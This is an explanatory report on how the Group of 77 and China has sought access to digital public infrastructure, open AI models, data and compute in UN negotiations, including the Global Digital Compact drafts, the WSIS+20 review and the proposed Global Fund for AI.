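# The Group of 77 and China on Digital Public Infrastructure and Open AI Resources

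## What is the Group of 77 and China, and what are digital public infrastructure and open AI resources?

The Group of 77 and China is the largest bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Its members agree on common positions on economic and development questions, then negotiate as one party, mostly with richer states. In recent years these questions have come to include who can use artificial intelligence (AI), on whose machines and at what price. Much of what the Group and its leading members ask for concerns digital public infrastructure (DPI) or open AI resources. DPI means shared digital systems on which many services run, such as a national payment network. Open AI resources are the models, datasets and other components of AI that their makers let others use.

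### The members, the chair and China

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 in Geneva on 15 June 1964, when they signed a joint declaration at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development. More countries joined later, but the Group kept its name for its historic significance. It had 134 members in October 2026, a little over two-thirds of the UN, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Mexico, a founding member, left after joining the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. It decided in 2023 to return, but the count has not changed. Developing countries have 86.4 per cent of the world's people and produce 58 per cent of its output, according to *60 years of Contribution of the Group of 77 and China* by Li and Danish (2024), who work at the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up. Some members of the Group have little in common. They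 include Singapore and Qatar as well as Haiti and South Sudan.

The Group lists China as a member, but the Chinese government does not consider the country one, which is why every statement carries the name "the Group of 77 and China". *China, always a member of the Global South* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, described the country as "not a member" that had always worked with the grouping. In Xinhua's *China firmly stands with G77 in safeguarding int'l fairness, justice* (2024), a foreign ministry spokesman used the phrase "the closest cooperation partner". Remaining formally outside the Group seems to have done little to limit China's influence in it. According to the Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024), an analysis by two researchers in Germany that draws on voting records and interviews with delegates, China went within a decade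 from silent observer to something like the Group's "big brother".

A chair speaks for the Group at UN headquarters in New York. The post rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Cuba held it in 2023, Uganda in 2024 and Iraq in 2025. Uruguay holds it in 2026, and Rwanda follows in 2027. The handover takes place partway through January. Uruguay took over on 14 January 2026 (Zhao, 2026, *Beijing congratulates Uruguay on assuming chairmanship of the Group of 77*), and a Cuban diplomat was still speaking for the Group on 22 January 2024, according to the Group of 77's list of statements for that year. The chair convenes the members and reads out what they have agreed, but has no authority to decide for them.

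The Group's agreed texts come from several levels. Heads of state meet in the South Summit, the Group's highest decision-making body, which has gathered only in 2000, 2005 and 2024. They can also hold a summit on a single theme, as they did in Havana in 2023. The foreign ministers meet in New York every September and adopt a long declaration. Between these meetings, diplomats from the country that chairs the Group deliver statements in ongoing negotiations.

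### How the Group agrees on wording

The Group takes every decision by consensus, which in UN practice means without a vote and without any member objecting. This protects every member in principle, however small, but a delegate has to be in the room to have any influence, because the Group has no system for written comments and keeps no minutes of its meetings. Many members' missions consist of a handful of diplomats, and the Global Observatory puts the number of states that take an active part at between 10 and 30. The Group also has no regional subgroups or thematic working groups, and the 27-member committee that once prepared its decisions no longer exists (Novoselova and Baumann, 2026). *Powerful but dysfunctional* (Baumann and Novoselova, 2026) lists a lack of informed input and the dominance of a few members among the Group's weaknesses. The lack of informed input probably matters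 more for AI than for older subjects such as trade or debt, on which developing countries have decades of practice.

In a typical year, only about 10 per cent of the Group's members vote against its majority in the General Assembly. Draguljić and Anspach (2025), in *Southern Solidarity*, found that the Group has stayed united in roll-call votes even as its members' incomes have diverged, and that the wealthiest members are the most likely to vote with it. But their interviews with diplomats suggested that such figures overstate the unity, because they exclude resolutions adopted without a formal vote, which make up most of those the General Assembly passes.

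Consensus softens the wording of the Group of 77's *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023). Its signatories "encourage discussions on the possibilities of establishing new platforms" for cooperation among developing countries, which does not commit them to establishing any. They think an international technology framework "should be considered". They want governments to use the flexibilities in intellectual property law "where applicable", with due account of national laws. Members with strong patent interests and members with none can both accept that wording, which is presumably why it survived. Consensus also adds conditions. In the Group's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the foreign ministers support the overall aim of the Secretary-General's plan to reform the UN, but insist that no cut in posts should harm the geographical representation of the Group's members.

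The Group's wording is much firmer when the duty falls on others. In Havana, its leaders rejected "technological monopolies" and sanctions against developing countries, and urged developed countries to mobilise money and technology "urgently". Readers can therefore learn fairly well from the Group's texts what its members want from rich states, but little about what the members would do themselves.

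It matters whether a speaker represents the Group or a single country. When a Uruguayan minister addressed a climate finance meeting in Türkiye in November 2026, the Group of 77 listed her words as a statement "on behalf of the Group of 77 and China". *Li Xi Attends and Addresses the Summit of the G77 and China* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records Li's address to the Havana summit as President Xi Jinping's special representative. He spoke there for China alone. A government can make its own statement as specific as it likes, but a Group statement must be acceptable to every member that attends. When a Group text doesn't mention a subject, it is therefore hard to tell whether the members disagreed about it or simply didn't get to it.

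### Digital public infrastructure and digital public goods

DPI is easiest to understand by following one payment. Suppose that a ministry of agriculture owes a farmer a drought grant of 50 dollars.

The ministry has to know that the person claiming the money is the farmer on its list. She gives her identity number and a fingerprint or one-time code, and the identity system checks these against its record and returns a yes or a no. (India's Aadhaar is the best-known system of this kind.) The ministry's bank then sends the payment network a message with the amount, the payer and an address for the farmer, often just her phone number. The network finds the account linked to that address and passes the instruction to her bank, which credits her within seconds. The two banks settle what they owe each other through the same network. The third layer, data exchange, carries facts that other offices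 hold. Before the payment, the land registry confirms to the ministry that she farms in the drought district. Afterwards, if she consents, a lender can see that the grant arrived.

The same three layers that deliver drought grants can also serve the pension office, a shop or a private insurer, which makes them infrastructure rather than one ministry's software. They aren't AI, but AI services can use them. An AI service for farmers, for example, needs to identify the farmer and get records about her land, and it may need to charge or pay her. A country with working DPI already has the systems to do this.

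Digital public goods are often mentioned alongside DPI, but DPI is defined by what a system does and who can build on it, while a digital public good is defined by its licence and its makers' conduct. A digital public good is open-source software, open data, an open AI model, an open standard or open content that others may copy and adapt. It must also meet conditions on law, privacy and safety. UN members later wrote a similar definition into the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation and AI.

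DPI can be built from a digital public good. For example, a government can run X-Road, the open-source data-exchange software that Estonia developed, as national infrastructure. DPI can also be proprietary. India's UPI and Brazil's Pix are instant-payment networks that whole economies use, but an outsider cannot download their core software and start a copy. A digital public good doesn't have to be infrastructure, either. A library of freely licensed schoolbooks qualifies, although no other service runs on it. If a poorer country's government wants a proprietary payment system like another country's, it has to negotiate for that system or build its own. With a digital public good, it can start from the code, although it still has to pay for servers and staff.

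### What a country needs in order to use AI

An AI model is of little use unless somebody runs it on suitable machines, gives it relevant data, checks its answers and connects it to the people it is for. The word "open" means different things when applied to the model, the machines, the data and the other resources involved.

| Ingredient | What it is | What "open" means | What openness leaves unsettled |
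| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The trained system that turns a question into an answer | Anyone may download it; on stricter tests, also study, change and share it | Whether it works in local languages |
| Data | Text, images and records for training, adapting and testing a model | A licence lets anyone reuse them | Whether the people in the records agreed |
| Compute | Specialised chips, data centres and electricity | Outsiders get free or cheap time on machines that someone else owns | Who pays for the machines, and who waits |
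| Skills | People who can choose, adapt, run and check a system | Free courses and public documentation | Whether trained people stay in the country |
| Connectivity | The networks between users and machines | Common technical standards and non-discriminatory access | Who pays for masts and cables |

Models, data and course materials cost almost nothing to copy, so a licence can make them available to everyone. Two countries cannot use the same chip at full capacity at the same time, however, so "open compute" can only mean that an owner shares it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of fast memory just to load, which requires several specialised chips working together. Smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop but give weaker results. Training a large model from scratch takes far more compute than running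 it.

For AI models, the important distinction is between open-weight and open-source. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, also called weights. A health ministry can then run the model on its own servers, which keeps patient records in the country, and train it further on local medical texts. But the developer may keep the training data and code secret. The ministry then cannot find out what the model learned from or how much of that was in the country's languages, and it cannot rebuild the model. The licence may also restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

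Open-source AI is meant to go further, giving others enough of the parts, and enough rights, to use, study, change and share the system. People disagree about how much is enough. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. The definition requires the parameters, the code and a detailed description of the training data, but it allows the developer to withhold data that cannot lawfully or safely be made public. Critics object that nobody can fully check or reproduce a model without its data. Defenders reply that a stricter rule would exclude models trained on, for example, medical records. In everyday use, many people, including diplomats, call any downloadable model "open source".

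### The Havana Declaration

The Group's starting point on these subjects is the declaration that its heads of state and government adopted in Havana on 16 September 2023, at a summit on science, technology and innovation under Cuba's chairmanship. Published accounts disagree on whether the declaration mentions AI. Digital Watch's *Havana declaration*, a summary from Diplo, which trains diplomats and follows digital policy, finds no reference to AI and contrasts this with the debate in the rest of the world. The Cuban news agency Prensa Latina reported a passage on AI.

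Prensa Latina is right. In paragraph 31 of 47, on the digital divide, the Group of 77 asks for urgent action against inequalities in "data generation, infrastructure and accessibility", both within and between countries, and for affordable and reliable connectivity. The paragraph ends with the document's only mention of AI, a call to ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". The Spanish original has the same clause.

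A second, more important discrepancy concerns open source. Digital Watch says the Group supports open-source models and suggests that this could shape its approach to AI negotiations, but the phrase in the adopted declaration is "open-science models". The leaders said they would support these so that citizens can see research results and scientific information. Open science means access to papers and findings, and a government can favour it without taking a view on whether AI developers should publish their weights. Digital Watch may have worked from an earlier draft, or someone may have misread a word. The adopted declaration contains no position on open-source or open-weight AI and no mention of digital public goods.

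The declaration does contain demands that could develop into such a position. The Group of 77 wanted developing countries to have preferential access to advanced technologies and unrestricted access to materials and equipment for information and communication technology. The declaration does not use the word "compute", but the second demand is broad enough to cover AI chips. A passage on skills also deals with the brain drain of specialists trained in the South. The declaration therefore touches on all five ingredients in the table except the model itself.

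It has nothing on DPI, which is more surprising. India had promoted DPI throughout its 2023 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, and the G20 leaders had endorsed the idea in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September, less than a week before the Havana summit opened. Digital Watch offers two possible reasons: the diplomats had no time to carry the language from one forum to the other, or China opposed it because DPI competes with its Belt and Road Initiative, the programme under which China finances infrastructure abroad. Both are conjecture. The dates fit the first explanation. The second is weakened by the fact that China, a G20 member, had just accepted the New Delhi text, although a government may accept a phrase in one forum and resist it in another. India also belongs to the Group and could have proposed the language, but the Group keeps no minutes, so the public record does not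 show whether anyone tried.

The leaders agreed in Havana to work towards "a strong and concerted position" on the Global Digital Compact, which was adopted a year later.

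## What did the Group seek in the Global Digital Compact, and what did it get?

The Group had its first chance to write the Havana promise into the Compact in February 2024, when UN members discussed an outline. Two ambassadors, Chola Milambo of Zambia and Anna Karin Enestrom of Sweden, ran the talks as co-facilitators, drafting the text and revising it after hearing from delegations. Members adopted the result on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation. Most of the drafts and three of the Group's statements are public, so anyone can check which requests ended up in the text. Showing that the Group put them there is harder, because delegations settled much of the wording in private and others may have wanted the same thing.

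### What the Group asked for

On 29 February a Ugandan diplomat read out the Group's comments on the outline. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), the Group asked for a mention of digital public goods "alongside digital public infrastructure", which suggests that DPI was already in the outline. It also wanted members to promote digital public goods and protect them from "unfair practices", but did not explain which practices. This request came straight after a passage on avoiding monopolies in data, so the Group may have been thinking of companies that build closed products from freely shared data or code.

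More broadly, the Group wanted capacity-building and transfer of technology and knowledge for AI, measurable commitments, and a way to monitor the means of implementation that developing countries receive. It also wanted the text to address sanctions ("unilateral coercive measures" in UN language) as an obstacle to getting technology.

The co-facilitators published their zero draft on 1 April. The Group replied four days later and thanked them for using some of its inputs. But it found "excessive caveating" wherever the draft dealt with technology transfer, namely the words "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", and called this unacceptable. It wanted every objective to include means of implementation, and asked who would be responsible for the draft's many commitments. It also asked the co-facilitators to postpone the first reading, planned for 12 April, so that delegations could consult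 their capitals and the Group could coordinate. The Group's members often have only a few diplomats in New York, too few to examine a technical text in a week.

By 16 May the Group's tone was friendlier, and it applauded revision 1 for cutting the text from more than 70 pages to 13 "without much alteration of the substance". The 70 pages were presumably a compilation of all the proposed amendments, since the zero draft was no longer than revision 1. The Group promised compromise and flexibility. It did not repeat its complaint about technology transfer, although it reserved the right to examine the draft more closely.

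### How the wording changed

Readers can follow the wording through five texts: the United Nations' zero draft of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), revision 1 as Digital Watch reproduces it, the United Nations' revision 2 and *GDC Rev 3* (2024), and the adopted *Global Digital Compact*.

| | Zero draft (1 April) | Revision 1 (May) | Revision 2 (26 June) | Revision 3 (11 July) | Adopted (22 September) |
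| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI models count as digital public goods | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for digital public goods | Free to use and adapt | Same | Same | Same | "Open", lawful, does no harm |
| "Multiple models" of DPI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open resources to develop by 2030 | Software, platforms, standards | Same | Data and AI systems added | Same | Software, data, AI models, standards |
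| DPI safeguards | Tailored to each society | Same | Tailored to each country | Usable in different contexts | Same |
| More investment in | DPI | DPI and digital public goods | Same | Same | Same |
| Passages on technology transfer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Those with "mutually agreed terms" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The Group's request to name digital public goods was met in the zero draft, which had a part on "Digital public goods and infrastructure". The Group expressed thanks for the use of its inputs, which makes some influence plausible. However, the UN Secretary-General had been promoting digital public goods since his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, so the co-facilitators might have included them anyway. Revision 1 added AI models to the definition. The Group did not request this in any of the three statements, so it should not get credit for the addition.

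The definition changed again at the end. Up to revision 3, a digital public good was something that "can be freely used and adapted". The adopted text just calls each item "open" and requires it to respect privacy and international law, meet recognised standards and cause no harm. This is close to the Secretary-General's earlier definition, which Open Future's *Democratizing AI* (2024) cites. The new conditions benefit the people whose data go into a model, but negotiators gave up the only phrase that explained what openness allows a user to do. A government could now argue that a model with a restrictive licence is an "open artificial intelligence model", and the Compact would not settle the matter.

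The zero draft had pointed to a possible test, "the digital public goods standard", which members would have recognised. The Digital Public Goods Alliance uses this standard to decide what to list in its registry. The co-facilitators dropped the reference to it in revision 1. According to *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025), the alliance has accepted applications for AI systems since May 2025. A listing does not involve a UN decision, however. In June 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) wrote that there was still no global consensus on what openness in AI means.

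The co-facilitators included members' recognition of "multiple models" of DPI in the zero draft, and it survived with small changes. It fits the Group's general insistence on national sovereignty, but the Group did not ask for it in any of the three statements. Fiona Alexander, who follows internet governance at American University, noticed "more caution" on DPI when a fourth revision leaked in late August (Alexander, 2024, on a public mailing list). The DPI paragraph and the safeguards commitment are the same, word for word, in revision 3 and the adopted text, so she was probably referring to the new conditions on digital public goods.

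The 2030 commitments became broader and vaguer. Revision 2 added open data and open AI to them. This matters more than including these resources in the definition, because governments now promise to "develop, disseminate and maintain" them. The promise to publish good practices and use cases of DPI hardly changed. The zero draft committed governments to increase funding for DPI and "strategically reallocate" it. From revision 1 onwards, they promised only to increase funding, but for digital public goods as well as DPI. None of these commitments ever included a figure. Other parts of the Compact did, but by revision 3 the co-facilitators had removed most of those figures, including a minimum internet speed of 10 megabits per second, a ceiling on broadband prices and a target of basic digital skills for 80 per cent of people. This was a loss for the Group, which had asked for measurable commitments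 in February, although in April it had also questioned how the co-facilitators had chosen the figures.

### The dispute over technology transfer

The Group used its strongest language on technology transfer and got very little. In a transfer, the owner of a technology, usually a company in a richer country, provides the patents, designs or know-how to users in a poorer one. The owner can refuse if the transfer is "voluntary", and must also agree to the price and conditions if it happens "on mutually agreed terms".

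Only one of the zero draft's three passages on technology transfer included the caveats "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". After the Group complained, the co-facilitators deleted "voluntary" and applied "on mutually agreed terms" to all three. In revision 3, they added a fourth passage with the same caveat. Deleting "voluntary" made almost no difference to technology owners, since a transfer on terms both sides have agreed to is voluntary anyway.

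The Group had argued that the caveats went beyond the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 2015 development plan. This was partly right. The Agenda also makes transfer subject to mutual agreement, but for environmentally sound technologies its target 17.7 adds "favourable terms, including on concessional and preferential terms". The Compact requires mutual agreement without mentioning favourable terms, so a health ministry can't cite it when asking for a cheaper licence for a diagnostic system.

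The fourth passage partly meets another request. The Group had wanted means of implementation to apply throughout the text, and in revision 3 they became one of the Compact's cross-cutting principles: members will "enhance partnerships to ensure the provision" of finance, capacity-building and technology. But the co-facilitators removed a sentence from revision 2 under which closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, thought that the other cuts to financing turned the new principle into an expression of good wishes.

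The AI chapter does not mention technology transfer, although the Group asked for it in both February and April. Since revision 2, the chapter has included a provision that may prove more useful, in which members "encourage" partnerships that increase access to open AI models and systems, open training data and compute. When a company publishes a model under an open licence, the licence sets the terms for everyone in advance, so a ministry in Malawi doesn't have to negotiate. But the company decides whether to publish, and the ministry still has to find the chips to run the model.

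Two of the Group's requests appear in no draft, one on protecting digital public goods from unfair practices and the other on sanctions. The closest provision to the first is a principle, in the text since revision 1, that inclusion in the digital economy requires tackling concentrations of technological capacity and market power.

### Who has to act, and who checks

The Compact is part of a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. Such resolutions are recommendations, so no court can enforce the words "We commit, by 2030", but other governments can cite them as a political promise in later negotiations.

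The Compact leaves the Group's question about responsibility unanswered. The "we" in its commitments means all governments alike, rich and poor. They are to develop open software, data and models "through multi-stakeholder cooperation" with companies, researchers and civil society, who may choose to endorse the Compact. It promises more investment "especially in developing countries" but specifies no amount or donor. Governments also carry out the whole Compact subject to their own policies, priorities and laws.

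The Compact provides for fewer reviews than first proposed. In the zero draft, which Digital Watch reproduces in full, the co-facilitators proposed a high-level review every two years, annual reports by the Secretary-General and a web portal where governments could report their progress each year. The reports might also have covered financial pledges, which would have come close to the monitoring that the Group wanted. Members instead adopted a single high-level review during the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, with a progress report from the Secretary-General to prepare for it. They also asked him for an implementation map showing who is contributing what, which he annexed to a report in July 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Revision 3 called for the map to identify possible deadlines for each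 commitment, but the adopted text does not.

The Group may have had mixed feelings about follow-up. It wanted to track what rich states provide, but it is hard to build a system that monitors donors closely without also monitoring other states. On 5 April the Group insisted that any follow-up respect national sovereignty, and it was wary of new mechanisms while the UN was short of cash.

### Safeguards for digital public infrastructure

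A farmer who uses a digital identity system to claim a drought grant can be denied it if her fingerprint doesn't scan and the office has no other way to check who she is. Officials could also use the system's records to track her from one service to the next. Safeguards are rules against such harms. They require another way to prove identity, limit who may combine data, and give people somebody to complain to.

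In September 2024, the month members adopted the Compact, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy and the UN Development Programme published the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework, which expert working groups had drafted. Governments can follow, adapt or ignore it. Its principles include doing no harm, excluding nobody and giving people an effective remedy, and it offers practical advice for each stage of a system's life, from planning to daily operation.

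The Compact includes a commitment to "develop and decide on" a set of safeguards by 2030. The framework reasonably fulfils the commitment to develop them, but member states have neither negotiated it nor decided on it, and the Compact does not specify which body should make that decision. A ministry designing an identity system can use the framework now, but a citizen excluded from that system gains no right from the framework unless her country writes one into law.

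### Is the Compact's infrastructure public enough?

Southern civil society writers wanted much more than this. In a critique of the zero draft, first published by the South Centre and republished by Bot Populi, an online magazine on digital justice, they complain mainly that the co-facilitators had reduced DPI to "shared digital systems". A system owned by one company can fit that description even if the company raises its fees, keeps the data or steers development towards what sells. The writers therefore demand public ownership and control of core digital infrastructure. They also point out that the United States and China account for about 90 per cent of the market value of the largest digital platforms. Unless that changes, they argue, open and interoperable systems in poorer countries will mostly give the same companies new markets.

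The wording did not change in response. A later article in Bot Populi, on the fourth revision, accused the negotiators of relying on private investment to build what the South lacks. Its best evidence comes from mobile internet, where companies built networks that many people still do not use. In 2023 only 5 per cent of the world's people lived outside the reach of a mobile broadband network, but another 38 per cent lived within reach and did not use one, with affordability among the main obstacles. The article also describes what happened when Meta announced a translation model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. Local organisations such as Ghana NLP and Lesan did better in several of those languages, but investors lost interest in local firms because Meta seemed to have solved the problem. The article calls instead for public finance, from aid budgets and a tax on digital companies,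 and for a publicly funded international AI laboratory modelled on CERN.

One argument for the looser wording is that countries with different systems could all sign a text about "multiple models". A bank-owned company runs India's UPI, while the central bank runs Brazil's Pix. A strict public-ownership rule would include Pix but probably exclude UPI, which India had just used its G20 presidency to promote. Other states buy their systems from private suppliers because they lack the people to build them. Under the looser wording, a country that prefers public ownership can still require it at home.

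The Group also had little room to open a new dispute. The co-facilitators had sent out revision 3 under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects within a set time, here 72 hours. The Group objected, as did the European Union, the United States and several others. DPI is not among the main disputes Surasky lists, which are internet governance, AI governance and follow-up. He also reports clashes within the Group. If the Group had reopened the DPI paragraph over ownership, it could have lost the paragraph altogether, and it had not asked for public ownership in any of its three statements.

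The flexible wording on ownership seems defensible because each government can decide that question for itself, but it doesn't help a weak government against a strong supplier. The complaint about finance is harder to answer, because passing a law for public ownership doesn't give a poor country the money to pay for it. The critics overstate how far the Compact relies on markets, because members also call on governments to make digital support part of development aid, with larger allocations. However, they don't specify how much larger those allocations should be.

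### What the WSIS+20 review added

The Group got another chance in 2025, when members were due to carry out a 20-year review of the UN's older programme for digital development. The World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, had produced that programme. The Group is attached to it and had asked from the start for the Compact to refer to it.

The Group's submission mainly sought predictable and concessional finance, recognition of states' sovereignty over their digital policies, and action on the concentration of technology in a few companies and countries, according to CADE's summary, *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*. The summary does not mention DPI or open AI models. By October the Group, now chaired by Iraq, was asking for a "more ambitious" text (*General Comments by the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*, 2025).

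Members adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025. On AI, the Group had sought stronger commitments on capacity-building and technology transfer, while the European Union and others wanted to keep to the Compact's approach. The outcome largely follows the Compact's approach, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), a British digital rights organisation. It also keeps to the Compact's direction on open AI. The RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, highlights a passage in the outcome on the need to share resources such as open models and data.

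Most of the new measures are tasks for UN agencies. An AI fellowship is to train government officials, although CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some members feared it would duplicate existing programmes. The ITU is to set up a task force on gaps in the financing of digital development, which will report in 2027, in time for the Compact's review. Neither the fellowship nor the task force obliges anyone to build DPI, publish a model or pay for either.

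## What does the Group want on AI models, data and computing power, and who could supply it?

During the WSIS+20 talks, UN members were also setting up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting they had promised in the Compact. The Group spoke at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 and four more times in 2026, the last time at the first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. These five statements contain most of what the Group has asked of AI suppliers since the Compact.

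### The Group's requests since the Compact

The G77 made its most specific request on 8 May 2026, when it called for better access to "data, computing resources, foundational models, and digital public goods". (A foundational model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular tasks.) It also wanted technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms". The Compact says "mutually agreed terms", so the Group was still pressing the argument it lost in 2024. It also objected to measures that restrict technology flows, but named no country. US limits on sales of advanced chips to China are the obvious example.

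In Geneva two months later, the G77 listed DPI among the gaps to close, along with compute, data, energy and skilled people. The Group ranked capacity-building first among its four priorities and finance second. The other two were coordination among UN bodies and using the Dialogue to arrange partnerships.

| Did the Group raise it? | Sept 2025 | Jan 2026 | April 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
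| Finance and capacity-building | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology transfer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access to data | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computing capacity | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access to AI models | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Digital public goods | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| DPI | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sanctions or technology restrictions | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
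| Global Fund on AI, by name | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Open-source AI | No | No | No | No | No |
| A shared international computing facility | No | No | No | No | No |

The G77 has repeatedly asked for finance and capacity-building. It asked for both at the launch, and in January 2026 it added that technology should flow "in particular from developed to developing countries", a phrase that puts little pressure on China. In the Group's yearly declaration, adopted in September 2025, the foreign ministers had already asked developed countries for technology transfer, capacity-building and finance for development in general.

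The Group never asked for open-source AI in these statements, but disagreement among its largest members probably isn't the reason. BRICS, a smaller bloc that includes Brazil, India and China, had backed open-source AI in July 2025, as Cardoso (2025) reported for Brazil's public news agency. The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, also supports it. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as a way to suit local languages and avoid "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". The Group may have preferred a wider term, since a government can get access to a foundational model either by downloading it or by buying a cheap subscription from a company. Members that buy from American companies or download Chinese models can all support that wording.

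### How open models became a theme of the Dialogue

The theme of open-source software, open data and open AI models was added late to the Dialogue's agenda. Negotiators had been working on the rules for the meeting since January 2025, and the theme first appeared in the draft of 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. It is not public who proposed the theme, so it can't be credited to the Group. The UN General Assembly kept it in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August.

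The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including the development of open models and how to build capacity in high-performance computing in developing countries. It doesn't require any government to publish a model or share a machine. The Group came closest to endorsing the theme of openness in April 2026, when it supported the Co-Chairs' proposed programme because the programme reflected all the subjects in the resolution. But it wanted more on finance, private companies' accountability, and the water and energy that data centres use. It also asked the Co-Chairs not to hold sessions at the same time, since many of its delegations are small.

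Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, and the Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a non-binding summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, they recorded calls for more investment in compute, data, skills and institutions, and stressed that developing countries should be able to shape AI as well as use it. The Group had made the same point in its speech. CADE's account does not mention open models, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the summary may still cover them.

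The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could produce a firmer outcome. Its Co-Chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the Compact's review. The draft that negotiators considered in June 2025 went further and provided for a separate resolution on AI governance before the review. The Group could still use the consultations to ask for agreed wording on open models.

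### What a free model costs to run

Suppose a health ministry downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to help nurses in rural clinics look up treatments. The download is free, but to answer a question, the ministry's machine has to hold all the parameters in the fast memory of its chips. At two bytes each, a common format, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes (GB). Many AI chips have 80 GB, so the ministry needs at least two of them.

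Two chips together have 160 GB of memory, which leaves at most 20 GB for the conversations in progress. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation takes up about a third of a megabyte. The ministry therefore has room for roughly 60,000 tokens at a time, so if nurses have fairly long conversations of 4,000 tokens each, 15 can use the model at once and others have to wait.

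The ministry can save money by storing each parameter in half a byte. This rounding loses some accuracy, but it shrinks the weights to 35 GB, so they fit on one chip with 45 GB to spare.

If the service runs day and night, the ministry rents each chip for 8,760 hours a year. Rental prices depend on the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract, so the table uses a round figure of two dollars per chip-hour for illustration.

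| Model | Memory for the weights | Fewest 80 GB chips | Yearly rent at an assumed $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion parameters, half a byte each | 35 GB | 1 | $17,520 |
| 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 GB | 2 | $35,040 |
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | $227,760 |

Even a poor country's health ministry could probably afford 35,000 dollars a year. But it would also have to pay an engineer to keep the service running and doctors to check the answers, and it might need to collect medical texts in local languages to train the model further. Serving every clinic in the country would take many such pairs of chips, and each clinic would need electricity and a connection. An open licence saves the ministry the price of the model, which is often not the largest expense.

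### The Global Fund on AI

In the Compact, members asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building. He responded in July 2025 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which divides countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0), where electricity and connections are unreliable and data scarce, to those that develop their own large models (tier 4). In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. He aims to give tier 0 countries a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, so that they can at least try out AI and reuse models that others have trained.

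His main proposal is a Global Fund for AI with an initial 1 to 3 billion dollars. It would make grants to a first set of countries over two to four years, after which they should find it easier to borrow from development banks. Split evenly among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, the money would come to 11 to 33 million dollars each. At the rent assumed above, 11 million dollars would pay for about 300 of the two-chip servers for a year, leaving nothing for other costs. The Fund could therefore help many countries get started, but it could not pay for their own data centres.

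Most of the money would come from governments and foundations. The Secretary-General also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising a billion dollars this way would require transactions worth 2 to 10 trillion dollars. He points to the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than 2.5 billion dollars for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. The total is encouraging, but the money has come in slowly, at around 130 million dollars a year. Governments that adopted the charge also made it compulsory for passengers, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time.

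Other options would change when or how countries pay. Donors could sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years and sell bonds against them to make the money available at once, as they have done for vaccines. This suits training and institutions better than chips, which will be out of date long before donors finish paying for them. Creditors could cancel a country's debt if it spends an equivalent sum on AI. Companies could give compute credits or training instead of cash, and the UN would match these offers to countries that ask for them. The Secretary-General expects some companies to contribute in return for access to new markets, so recipients have reason to read the conditions carefully.

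A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and others would guide the Fund, and independent experts would assess proposals. The report does not specify how seats or votes would be divided. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the Secretary-General uses as a model, has recipient governments on its board. Control of the Fund will matter to the Group, which insists on national priorities, but the Group raised no objection to the proposed governance in its statements on the Dialogue.

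Progress on the Fund has been slow. According to UN India, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the target was 3 billion dollars, less than one per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that on 17 July he said he would "soon" present recommendations for the Fund. No government seems to have announced a pledge by then. The Group has supported the Fund without pressing hard for it. In April it complained that the Dialogue's programme left out the Fund, but in Geneva it called only for voluntary financing options to be put into operation and did not name the Fund.

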